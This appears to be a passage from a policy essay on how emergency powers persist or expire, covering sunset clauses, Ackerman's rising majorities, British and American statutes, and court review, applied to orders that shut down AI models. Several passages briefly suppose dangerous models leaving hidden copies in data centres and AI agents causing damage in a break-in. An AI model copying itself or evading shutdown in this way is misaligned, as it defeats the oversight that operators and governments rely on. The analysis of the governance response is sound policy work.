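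Public habituation is the hardest of these mechanisms to demonstrate, since silence could also mean approval, and people do sometimes object. In December 1950 a London motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show a policeman his identity card. The High Court upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way. The government abolished the cards in February 1952, almost seven years after the war ended.

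### Higgs's ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs combined several of these mechanisms into one theory in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. He argued that government expands in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis.

In Higgs's account, the public first demands that the government do something. Officials then hide part of the cost by giving orders instead of raising taxes. Conscription, for example, lets an army pay soldiers less than volunteers would ask for, so part of the war's cost never appears in the budget. When the crisis ends, some agencies survive, and courts have by then approved new kinds of intervention. Officials can also revive what they abolished. The War Finance Corporation, which lent to businesses in the First World War, became the model for a similar agency in 1932.

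Higgs gave most weight to a change in beliefs. Once people have seen the government set prices or direct industry, they find it less strange and resist it less the next time. He therefore cared more about the range of decisions the government controls than about how much it spends. He also described a crisis without a ratchet, the depression of the 1890s, when President Grover Cleveland's administration mostly refused to intervene in the economy. Higgs attributed this refusal to the beliefs that prevailed at the time.

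Governments have also grown without such crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest public sectors in the world. Rising incomes, wider voting rights and ageing populations tend to raise spending, so some of the growth Higgs attributed to crises might have happened anyway. American federal spending fell from about 41% of the economy in 1945 to about 11% in 1948, close to its level in 1940, then rose again with the Korean War. Higgs's defenders can count that rise as another turn of the ratchet, but attributing each rise to a new crisis does not show that the previous crisis had much lasting effect.

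Claims about where government would have been without a crisis are also hard to test, because nobody can observe that. And some crisis measures last because they work. The federal government began insuring bank deposits in response to the banking crisis of the early 1930s, and hardly anyone wants it to stop.

The ratchet theory is most convincing as a description of how particular powers survive, such as those under the Trading with the Enemy Act, but much less convincing as a general rule that emergency powers outlast their emergencies.

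### What a wider sample shows

Historians write about emergency powers in Weimar Germany and Mubarak's Egypt because those cases turned out so badly. They pay little attention to a state of emergency declared after a flood and lifted three weeks later. The well-known cases can therefore show how emergency powers become permanent, but not how often they do.

The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt count at least 137 countries that declared an emergency between 1985 and 2016, and 99 governments that did so in the spring of 2020. They call a constitution's rules on emergencies its "emergency constitution". Most of these let the executive suspend rights such as free movement and assembly, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*.

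Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, examined whether constitutional emergency rules help governments cope with natural disasters. They chose natural disasters because politicians do not cause them, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the crisis. They compared countries whose constitutions give the executive different amounts of emergency power, adjusting for the severity of each disaster. More people died where the executive had more power. Basic human rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

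The result on deaths was unexpected, and the paper's preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. That would explain the damage to rights better than the deaths, unless leaders who are busy gaining power neglect the rescue. Another possibility is that countries with weak institutions both write stronger emergency powers and run worse rescue services. Researchers cannot assign constitutions to countries at random, so this comparison cannot fully rule that out. The finding does count against the assumption that more executive power saves lives, but it does not show that a particular power, such as ordering an evacuation, is harmful.

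In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali examined whether governments obeyed their own constitutions, and classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unlawful. Unlawful emergencies were more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters, and in autocracies than in democracies. Among the 97 emergencies declared in response to domestic events, governments broke the rules more often in countries that were in recession, had two legislative chambers, or allowed emergencies on many grounds.

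The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and also more likely in countries with a better record on the rule of law. One possible reason is that democracies have more rules to break. A government that needs approval from two chambers can act unlawfully by skipping one, while a dictator may need no approval at all. But loosening the rules would probably not help, since countries with more permissive emergency provisions also had a higher risk.

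These studies mainly concern deaths, rights and legality, so they do not give a rate at which emergency powers become permanent. A lawful emergency can last a long time. The American emergencies in force in 1973 were lawful, and so were most of the steps that kept Egypt's in place for three decades.

### Emergencies that ended

After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson gave up his wartime authority and asked Congress to repeal the emergency statutes. According to the Senate committee, Congress kept only a food-control measure and the Trading with the Enemy Act. Britain ended wartime detention without trial in May 1945, the day after victory in Europe, but kept food rationing until 1954 because food was still scarce.

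Most American price controls from the Second World War ended in 1946, but rent controls lasted longer because millions of tenants benefited from them. Truman lifted the controls on meat that October, shortly before congressional elections, because shortages had made voters furious, and he ended most of the others in November. New York State took over its share of the federal rent control system in 1950, and a small number of New York City apartments still have controlled rents that date back to that system.

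Health emergencies have often ended too. President Barack Obama declared one over swine flu in October 2009 and apparently never renewed it, so it lapsed a year later under the 1976 Act. The Covid-19 emergency lasted just over three years. In August 2022 the Biden administration used it to justify cancelling over $400 billion of student debt, and the following month Biden said the pandemic was over. Congress ended the emergency in April 2023, the only one of its 16 attempts to terminate an emergency that had become law (Greene, 2025, *National Emergencies Act*). Biden had already planned to end it a month later, so he had little reason to veto the resolution.

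In several of these cases, a clear end to the emergency helped end the powers. Everyone knew when the world wars were over, but nobody can say when terrorism or bad relations with Iran will end. It also helped when the powers burdened ordinary voters. Meat shortages affected nearly every American household, but sanctions mostly affect foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections.

Organised opponents can end an emergency measure quickly. After Hurricane Katrina in September 2005, President George W. Bush suspended a law that set minimum wages for workers on federal construction contracts. Trade unions and members of both parties objected, and he restored it within two months.

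In an AI emergency, these conditions would apply to some powers but not others. Monitoring data centres for hidden copies of a model, for example, is much more likely to become permanent than a shutdown order. A shutdown order would hurt a large company and its customers, who would press the government to lift it, although rival companies might prefer it to continue. Monitoring would not noticeably affect most voters, and it would have no natural end unless the response plan had set one.

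## Making emergency powers expire automatically

A legislature can limit an emergency that has no clear end by using a *sunset clause*, which ends a law or power on a set date unless someone renews it. A politician who fears being blamed for ending the emergency can then let it lapse. But the National Emergencies Act has such a clause, and presidents have still kept some emergencies going for decades with one-page notices. Whether a sunset clause works depends on what expires, how soon, who can renew it and how hard renewal is.

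### What should expire

Legislators can put the end date on the law that creates a power, on the declaration that activates it, or on each order an official issues. A date on the law forces them to reconsider whether the power should exist at all, but it could fall in the middle of a crisis. The Defense Production Act lapsed in late 2025 because Congress had not extended it in time. To avoid a lapse during a crisis, a law could stay in force for an extra 60 days if its end date fell during a declared emergency, though a president might then declare an emergency to extend the law.

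An expiry date on the emergency declaration ends all the powers that depend on it. Each order can also have its own expiry date, which protects the company that received it, but only if the official cannot issue an identical order as soon as the first one expires. An AI law would be safest if orders expired after days or weeks, the declaration after about a month, and the statute itself after a few years.

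Whether an emergency power lapses or continues when no vote is held matters at least as much as the length of the period, because it determines whether the government needs votes to keep the power or its opponents need votes to end it.

### Rome's six-month limit

In the Roman Republic, the Senate could ask a consul, one of the two chief magistrates, to appoint a dictator. The dictator outranked every other magistrate and usually commanded an army, though some dictators only supervised an election. He could serve for at most six months, and custom required him to resign sooner if he finished the job. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an invading army in 458 BC and was back on his farm in about two weeks. The consul who declared the crisis gave the emergency powers to someone else, whereas an American president who declares an emergency gains them himself.

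Rome's six-month limit on dictatorships held for roughly three centuries, until the Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. In 82 BC the general Sulla captured Rome with his own army and became dictator with no end date, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar held the office for 11 days in 49 BC, then for a year, then for ten years, and early in 44 BC he took it for life. Senators murdered him that March, and Mark Antony had the office abolished.

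Rome's six-month limit on dictators failed once soldiers were more loyal to their general than to the Senate. An end date works only if the people who carry out an official's orders stop obeying once that date passes. If the government ordered a company to shut down a model in an AI emergency, the law could help by letting the company switch it back on without permission as soon as the order lapsed.

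### Ackerman's rising majorities

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, designed a system that makes each renewal of emergency powers harder than the last. He proposed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and answered his critics in *This Is Not a War* (2004). Under his system, only a major terrorist attack could start an emergency. The president could then act alone for a week or two, until Congress could meet and vote. The table applies Ackerman's percentages to a House of Representatives with all 435 members voting.

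| Period | Majority required | Yes votes needed | No votes that end the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | None | None | None |
| Next two months | Simple majority | 218 | 218 |
| Two months after that | 60% | 261 | 175 |
| Two months after that | 70% | 305 | 131 |
| Each later two-month period | 80% | 348 | 88 |

The Senate would have to approve each extension too, so in the final stage 21 senators could end the emergency. Ackerman expects nearly every legislator to support the president just after an attack. The rising thresholds give power to a minority that becomes willing to oppose the president sooner than the rest. His plan also gives opposition parties special access to information, because they would struggle to judge an emergency from the president's speeches alone.

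It is also essential to Ackerman's plan that an emergency lapses unless Congress votes to extend it. The National Emergencies Act already requires Congress to review each emergency every six months, but Congress had never done so, and the emergencies continued anyway. Under Ackerman's plan, a president who wanted to keep emergency powers would have to push Congress for a vote.

Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects that 21% of legislators could end a power that the other 79% still thought necessary. People in danger can underestimate a threat as well as panic about it. Ackerman accepts this risk because he thinks governments are more likely to keep powers for too long. His choice is reasonable for mass detention but less so for AI. If investigators were still finding hidden copies of a dangerous model after seven months, an industry that wanted the search to stop would need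 to persuade only 88 members of the House.

Cole also doubts that one timetable suits every power. A country might tolerate soldiers on its streets for a few days but need financial controls for longer, and it might need better intelligence about terrorists permanently. Ackerman concedes that fixed two-month votes could waste money, for instance on reservoir checkpoints that Congress then votes to close. He still wants one vote on the whole package, so that voters can see who is responsible. If Congress voted on each power separately, he argues, security agencies could quietly lobby to keep their favourites.

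How long a power lasts may not be the main problem. Cole points out that the American government rounded up people after the 2001 attacks and released most of them within several months. The injustice was detaining them without good reason to suspect them individually. A power can even do harm when no one activates it. Congress authorised emergency detention in 1950. No president ever used the law, but the FBI spied on people to decide whom to detain, and by 1954 its list had 26,174 names.

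Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, predict that politicians would overuse the "emergency" label once it existed. If terrorists killed a dozen people in a shopping mall, few politicians would want to tell the victims' families that it was not an emergency. After several false alarms, the public might come to regard declarations as political theatre. They also argue that preventing attacks may take narrow, lasting powers rather than the broad, brief ones Ackerman proposes.

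Ackerman replies that legislators would not get used to voting for curfews and mass arrests, because they would have to face angry constituents each time. This is plausible for the powers he had in mind, but much less so for monitoring data centres, which few voters would notice.

He does agree with Cole that a president will ignore a strict emergency law if other laws grant the same powers with fewer conditions, so Congress would have to repeal or narrow those laws too. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this for AI by making its own procedure the only one.

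### Two British laws

Britain's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* shows why Ackerman wanted those repeals. Under its strict limits, ministers can make emergency regulations only if the need is urgent and existing law may be too slow or too weak. The regulations must also be appropriate, proportionate and compatible with human rights law. Parliament has seven days to approve them and can amend them. They expire after 30 days. Ministers may then make new ones, but Parliament must approve those too.

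No government had used the emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 when Covid-19 arrived, and ministers argued that the Act was for emergencies that left no time to pass a bill. The House of Commons committee on constitutional affairs (PACAC) weighed the legal arguments on both sides in *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government's handling of Covid-19*. By using other laws, ministers also avoided a parliamentary vote every 30 days. The Cabinet Office invited comments on the Act until October in its *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* (2026), so the government has a chance to reconsider it.

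Parliament passed the *Coronavirus Act 2020* instead. Some MPs wanted it to expire sooner than the planned two years, and the government offered them a vote every six months as a compromise, according to the Hansard Society's *Coronavirus Act renewal*. If the Commons rejected a motion that the temporary powers "should not yet expire", ministers had to end them within 21 days. If no vote took place, the powers continued until the two years were up, whereas a six-month sunset clause would have ended them.

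The votes also tested Ackerman's idea of a single package. The Conservative MP David Davis warned in March 2020 that MPs might have to accept one or two bad measures to keep eight good ones, which would make the vote a "rubber stamp" (quoted in CVRO 2021, a University of Birmingham project on the review of pandemic laws). Local Government Lawyer's *Parliament was not given enough of a say on Coronavirus Act* reports that a committee of MPs later also criticised the votes as "take it or leave it".

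A no vote would also have put at risk the financial support that the government had set up under the Act, such as the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of people who could not work. England's lockdown rules would have stayed in force, because they mostly relied on a public health law from 1984. A single vote, which Ackerman hoped would make responsibility clear, would here have misled voters who thought it was about lockdowns.

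The Commons renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. The yes votes were 93% and 86% of the votes cast, enough to pass even Ackerman's final threshold. But the 330 MPs who voted yes in September were only 51% of the Commons' 650 members. A rising majority requirement would be a much stronger check if it were measured against all members instead of votes cast.

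Most of the temporary powers in the UK's Coronavirus Act ended by March 2022, but one that let coroners in England and Wales hold inquests into Covid-19 deaths without a jury outlasted the deadline. The UK government's *14th Coronavirus Act report* (2022) explains that ministers extended this power until Parliament had put it into another law, which kept it in force for two more years and let a minister extend it again. The power may have been sensible, since it spared bereaved families a long wait.

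### American bills that would require a vote

In 1976, Congress gave itself the power to end a national emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983 (Protect Democracy, *How the ARTICLE ONE Act fixes a glaring gap in emergency powers*). Congress has since needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

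The ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless both chambers approved it by a simple majority. The Senate was considering a version in 2019 (Aftergood, *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of "National Emergencies"*, 2019), and a House committee approved another in September 2024 (Office of Rep. Steve Cohen, *Congressmen Cohen and Roy Reintroduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026). Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, and Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, introduced the latest version on 20 August 2026 (Office of Rep. Chip Roy, *Rep. Roy & Rep. Cohen Introduce Bipartisan ARTICLE ONE Act*, 2026).

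The 2023 text of the *ARTICLE ONE Act* would give committees ten days to consider a resolution of approval, which senators could not filibuster. Members could remove individual powers from the list, which would address Davis's complaint. Congress would then have to vote each year to renew the emergency. A president who lost a vote could not declare another emergency over "the same circumstances" for the rest of the term.

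That last rule would be hard to apply to AI. A president could argue that a new model, or a new way around an old model's safeguards, was a new circumstance. The bill also delays the 30-day clock if Congress is physically unable to meet. This keeps emergency powers from expiring because an attack on Washington stopped Congress from meeting, but it could leave the president without a check for as long as the disruption lasted. A small emergency committee of legislators would help provide that check.

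The bill would not have affected the June 2026 order against Fable and Mythos, which needed no declaration of emergency and lasted only 18 days.

A competing bill, the *Limiting Emergency Powers Act of 2025*, has the same 30-day limit but would let an approved emergency last two years from its proclamation. The table compares the main designs.

| Design | What ends, and when | Who can renew it | If the legislature does not vote |
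|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | The dictator's term, after six months | Nobody | Power ends |
| National Emergencies Act | The declaration, after a year | The president | Power continues if the president renews it |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Regulations, after seven days without approval or 30 days with it | Ministers and both Houses | Power ends |
| Coronavirus Act | Most of the Act, after two years | Ministers, for up to six months at a time | Power continues until the two-year date |
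| ARTICLE ONE Act | The declaration, after 30 days and then yearly | The president and both chambers | Power ends |

### What happened to the Patriot Act

Congress included a sunset clause in the USA PATRIOT Act that set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. Those two covered orders for business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. Congress extended them once in 2010 and twice in 2011.

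Most legislators did not know how officials were using the power over business records. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency used it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The next deadline, 1 June 2015, gave critics leverage because the programme would lose its legal basis if Congress did nothing. A federal appeals court also put pressure on Congress that May by ruling the programme unlawful. The provisions lapsed for a day, and Congress then renewed them in a law that ended the bulk collection.

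The provisions expired again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different bills to renew them, and a compromise failed after President Trump threatened a veto. Officials could still use the old powers for investigations that had already begun.

The first expiry deadline mainly gave Congress an occasion to make the powers permanent. Later deadlines led to a real reform and eventually to a lapse, though the lapse came more than 18 years after the attacks. The deadlines helped most once the public knew what the government was doing, so an AI law should require officials to publish, well before each renewal vote, how they have used a power.

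### How often legislators should vote

If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, regardless of earlier votes, a power has about a 28% chance (0.9^12) of surviving 12 renewals. Twelve renewals take one year with monthly votes and 12 years with yearly votes, so on these assumptions, frequent votes end most powers far sooner.

Legislators who voted to renew an emergency power last month will probably do so again if nothing has changed, so 12 monthly votes are less likely to end it than 12 independent votes would be. Suppose the chance of defeat starts at 10% and halves after each renewal, as voting yes becomes a habit. The power then has about an 81% chance of surviving 12 votes, and if it does, it will almost certainly continue indefinitely.

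American experience looks more like the second case. Of the 16 national emergencies that began between June 2001 and April 2010, presidents renewed 12 at least 14 times. If each renewal had a 90% chance, fewer than four of the 16 would have lasted that long. A chance of about 98% fits the record much better. Those renewals needed only a president's signature, but a required vote can become routine too. Israel has been under a declared emergency since 1948, and its parliament now has to renew it at least once a year. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes how these renewals stopped involving serious reassessment. Ackerman's rising majorities are meant to counter this tendency by making successive renewals harder to pass.

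The pace of AI progress is another reason to keep these periods short. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, about 110 days, time horizons would reach about 1.2 times their starting level in 30 days (2^(30/110)), so legislators voting on day 30 would face much the same situation as on day one. If progress ran ten times faster, horizons would double every 11 days and reach about 6.7 times that level in 30 days. Over the 90 days of a final order under the FRONTIER Act, they would reach about 1.8 times their starting level at METR's pace but roughly 300 times at the faster one, so the findings behind the order could be badly out of date long before it expired.

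At the faster pace, a legislature would have to vote every three days to keep growth between votes to 1.2 times. It could not examine the evidence properly in that time, and members would soon renew the power out of habit. A better arrangement would have the technical body update its findings every few days and require the minister to change or drop any order the findings no longer supported. The legislature could then vote monthly on whether the emergency should continue.

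### What expiry cannot undo

The effects of an emergency power may remain after it lapses. Under the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, the expiry of emergency regulations does not affect anything already done under them. The 2023 ARTICLE ONE text goes further by cancelling emergency contracts and returning unspent money, but it leaves penalties and legal duties from the emergency in place. Neither could restore a model whose weights a company had deleted on government orders.

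Officials should start with orders they can reverse. They could disable one dangerous ability, then restrict who may use the model, then pause it and keep its weights in secure offline storage. The Kill Switch Act's duty to preserve weights would support this approach. Deletion should require a judge's approval, except perhaps when thieves are about to take the weights and staff have no other way to stop them. Keeping a dangerous model always carries some risk, but deletion is irreversible, and officials can still order it later.

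Ownership is also hard to return. During the First World War, the American government seized the US business of the German drug company Bayer under the Trading with the Enemy Act. It sold the company, along with the Bayer name in the United States, to an American firm in December 1918, a month after the fighting stopped. Bayer regained full US rights to its name only in 1994, as part of a purchase that cost about $1 billion. With the railways, the government took only temporary control, from December 1917 to March 1920, and paid the owners for the use. A government that needed an AI company's computers in a crisis should likewise take temporary control of them without taking ownership.

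Secrets are harder still, because an inspector who has learned how a company trains its models cannot forget it when the emergency ends. Ackerman suggested that security services might have to erase surveillance data after an emergency, but he called this a partial solution at best. An AI law could require inspectors to work on the company's own machines, require a record of everyone who saw the material, and bar those people from working for a rival for a few years. It could also require the government to destroy any copies of the weights it had taken and let an independent inspector confirm that it had done so.

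Money can make up for some of the remaining harm. Ackerman wanted the government to pay innocent people it had detained, just as it pays landowners when it takes their land for a motorway. The Constitution may not require similar payments to American companies. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that the government did not have to pay for oil facilities in Manila that the army had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Courts might also deny payment to a company whose model the government destroyed in an emergency, so a shutdown law should state when the government will pay.

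Compensation could also reward a company for causing the danger. Ackerman faced a similar problem with detainees who turned out to be terrorists, and he proposed making them repay their compensation. Under a shutdown law, the government could pay a company promptly and recover the money if investigators later found it had broken safety rules. A minister worried about a large bill might hesitate in a real crisis. Paying from a central fund, instead of the minister's own budget, would reduce that worry.

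Neither money nor an end date can restore a company's lead over its rivals. During a 90-day halt, a competitor improving at the pace METR has measured would increase its time horizon by a factor of about 1.8, so a company that was less than three months ahead would restart behind. Officials could reduce this unfairness by applying the same order to every model with the same dangerous ability, though as of June 2026 the government reportedly had no plans to do so. They could also let the company continue safety research on the halted model. They could not stop a foreign rival from catching up, so they should treat the lost lead as a permanent loss when deciding whether to issue the order.

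## Oversight by legislatures and courts

An end date does not limit an emergency power until that date arrives, and even a monthly vote would have come too late for the 18-day order against Fable and Mythos. While the power is in use, the legislature and the courts are mainly responsible for making officials justify it or stop using it.

### How Congress lost its veto

The original National Emergencies Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president could not veto. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) explains that senators could not filibuster the resolution either, because the act specified that each chamber "shall vote" after three days of debate.

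The Supreme Court ended this in 1983, in a case about deportation. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had let him stay. The House of Representatives then used a similar veto to overrule the judge. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Court found such vetoes unconstitutional because they changed the law without following the steps for making one. Both chambers must pass a bill and present it to the president, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha*. The decision affected nearly 200 other statutes, according to Lawfare's *The Supreme Court’s Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers*.

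In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution it could use to end a national emergency with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Greene records that Charles Mathias, who had helped lead the 1973 inquiry into emergency powers, sponsored the change. Mathias argued that Congress could still override a veto or withhold money. Withholding money might stop a president from building something, but it might not stop an AI shutdown order, which costs the government almost nothing.

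In February 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. Less than a month later, the House had voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate had agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution the day after the Senate's vote, and neither chamber could override him, as Manne and Weinberger recount in *Trust the Process*. The House majority was 40 votes short of the two-thirds needed, and the Senate majority was eight short. Under the 1976 rules, which did not allow a veto, the emergency would have ended with the Senate's vote. Instead it lasted until President Biden ended it in January 2021.

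Congressional leaders can also prevent a vote. The act gives a committee 15 calendar days to consider a resolution and the full chamber three more to vote on it. In 2025 the House decided that the remaining days of its session "shall not constitute a calendar day" for resolutions against emergencies that Trump declared that February, so the deadlines never arrived. National Taxpayers Union's *When Is a Calendar Day Not a Calendar Day* quotes the rule, and a letter from Senator Kaine's office counts four votes for such rules.

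An attempt to extend the ban failed in February 2026, when three Republicans joined the Democrats. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind Trump's tariffs on Canada. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* points out that many Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs still voted with Trump because he was certain to veto the resolution. The Washington Times (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson had wanted to leave the matter to the executive and the courts.

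The ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse the default, so that an emergency ends unless Congress votes to continue it. The president could no longer prolong an emergency by vetoing a resolution to end it, and if congressional leaders blocked a vote, the emergency would end.

### Reports and opposition-led committees

Legislators also need to know what officials are doing with a power. The six-monthly reviews required by the National Emergencies Act have helped them little. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, but Greene found no public record of Congress discussing whether to end any emergency in about the next 25 years.

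The act also requires the president to report emergency spending, but Congress would learn very little about a shutdown order from those reports. A useful report would contain the order itself, the technical finding behind it, the law officials relied on and the milder steps they rejected. It could be due within 48 hours, the War Powers Resolution's deadline for telling Congress that troops have gone into combat.

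Some of that material would have to stay secret, so a committee with security clearances would read it first. But such a committee can learn of an abuse and be unable to disclose it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew how the government was using the Patriot Act to collect phone records, but in May 2011 he could only warn that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they found out. Edward Snowden revealed the program two years later.

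Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, proposes giving the opposition control of the committees that oversee an emergency. Opposition members would hold most of the seats, and the majority would choose each chair from three opposition candidates. The government would have to hand over every document immediately, and the committees would decide how much to share. They would report to the other legislators, in secret session if necessary, before each of the rising-majority votes in his plan. After the emergency, an opposition-led inquiry would publish its findings within a year.

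In the United States, Ackerman would count the party that does not hold the presidency as the opposition, even if it controls Congress. He notes that opposition parties already chair important committees in Germany and Britain. He acknowledges that the Senate committee Harry Truman led during the Second World War is an exception to his argument, because it investigated a president of its own party effectively.

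In August 2026, five Democratic senators could only write a letter asking what standards the administration had applied to Fable and Mythos. Under Ackerman's rule, an opposition-led committee could have demanded the documents. The main drawback is that some members would use confidential material to embarrass the government, and officials who feared this might stop putting their doubts in writing. The rule also depends on the opposition disagreeing with the government, and only one senator voted against the Patriot Act in October 2001.

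### What judges review, and what they avoid

Judges can ask whether an emergency exists, whether officials acted within the law they cite, and whether the measure goes further than the danger requires. They are most reluctant to ask the first question, because ministers have intelligence and advisers that judges lack, and a judge who wrongly ends an emergency might share the blame for deaths. But if no court will ask it, a president can invent a crisis. *Manufactured Emergencies*, a *Yale Law Journal* article (2020), argues that partisanship and the manipulation of information have made this easier and more tempting.

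The best-known example of deference is *Korematsu v. United States*. In May 1942 the army ordered people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, to leave the area around San Francisco. Fred Korematsu, who was born in Oakland, stayed, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three, accepting the army's claim that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

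Government lawyers had withheld official reports that contradicted the army's claims of spying. A federal judge overturned the conviction in 1983, after researchers found the documents. Five years later Congress apologised and gave each survivor of the internment $20,000.

Judges are more willing to block emergency action when they can decide the case by reading a statute. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he had no authority to do so. Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and had decided against it, so the majority did not need to decide how serious a steel shortage would be. Truman returned the mills, and a strike of more than seven weeks followed.

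The U.S. Supreme Court took the same approach in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the sanctions law, IEEPA. The Court held by six votes to three that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them. It did not decide whether the emergencies were real, a question the government argued no court could review.

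Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues would have gone further, writing that Congress must speak clearly when it gives away enormous powers, even in an emergency law. They added that, under the government's reading of the law, only a "veto-proof majority" in Congress could restrain the president. Three other justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case.

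The tariff ruling would help a company if officials tried to shut down its data centre by calling it a radio device. It would help much less against an order to cut off foreign customers, because IEEPA expressly lets the president prohibit transactions.

Britain's Belmarsh case is the clearest example of judges asking whether a measure was necessary. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Human rights law allowed this only in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the emergency strictly required. Eight of the nine judges accepted that such an emergency existed, but seven of those eight found the detentions unnecessary. The ninth, Lord Hoffmann, thought terrorism did not threaten the nation's life.

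Public Law for Everyone's *Belmarsh and the UK constitution #2* (2013) explains one argument that persuaded the judges in the Belmarsh case. The government managed equally dangerous British suspects without locking them up, so it was hard to see why foreign suspects had to be in prison. Before this case, British courts had almost always deferred to the government on national security. They became less deferential largely because of the Human Rights Act 1998, in which Parliament told judges to check government decisions against human rights. A legislature that wants judges to examine AI orders closely should therefore tell them to do so in legislation.

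American courts can normally strike down an agency's decision if its reasons are inadequate, but Congress has exempted export control orders from this review. To challenge another letter like the one in June, a company would have to argue that the order exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

| Case | Measure began | Final ruling | Time taken | In the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Korematsu* | May 1942 | December 1944 | 31 months | The government kept families in camps |
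| *Youngstown* | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952 | 55 days | The government controlled the mills |
| Belmarsh | December 2001 | December 2004 | Almost 3 years | Most of the suspects stayed in prison |
| *Learning Resources* | February 2025 | February 2026 | Just over a year | Importers paid the tariffs |

The fastest of these cases took three times as long as the whole June 2026 shutdown. A measure's effects while a case is pending can matter more than the ruling. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs long before the Supreme Court did but paused their own rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The government had collected over $130 billion by the time it lost, and imposed replacement tariffs under another law within hours, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning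 Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

### Two courts and one AI company

Two courts ruled differently in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department. The department labelled the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one of the designations on 26 March 2026, about three weeks after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington left the other in force, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026).

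According to MeriTalk, the Washington judges weighed financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the military obtains AI during a war. At full arguments in May, they asked whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's systems justified the designation. One judge called the designation "a spectacular overreach", while another seemed to think the court should not second-guess the department, according to the legal blog Notice & Comment.

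In late August the California judge ruled for Anthropic. She found that the department had retaliated against the company for its public criticism rather than responded to a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim", which a judge can determine without knowing how a language model works. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and the Washington case was still pending at that point.

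The government was also slow to give its reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the Washington court that it did not receive a determination dated 3 March until 19 March. It had already sued on 9 March, according to *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026). A 16-day delay would have lasted nearly as long as the entire June shutdown.

### When a judge should see a shutdown order

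A shutdown law could require officials to get a judge's permission first, as with a search warrant. A duty judge can hear an urgent application by telephone within hours. But much of the Hugging Face break-in took place within 13 hours, so AI agents could do a great deal of damage during even a short wait for a ruling.

Whether to require a hearing before a shutdown depends on how the harm from delaying justified orders compares with the harm from mistaken ones. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that only 15 of every 100 shutdown orders respond to a real danger, about the share of true warnings from a single alarm in the earlier example. A hearing beforehand would delay every justified order by half a day and prevent half of the mistaken ones. Without the hearing, a judge would correct those same mistakes three days after the shutdown.

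For every 100 orders, the earlier hearing lets dangerous models run for 7.5 extra days in total (15 × 0.5) and prevents 127.5 days of needless shutdown (85 × 0.5 × 3). The earlier hearing is therefore worthwhile if a day with a dangerous model running does less than 17 times as much harm as a day of needless shutdown.

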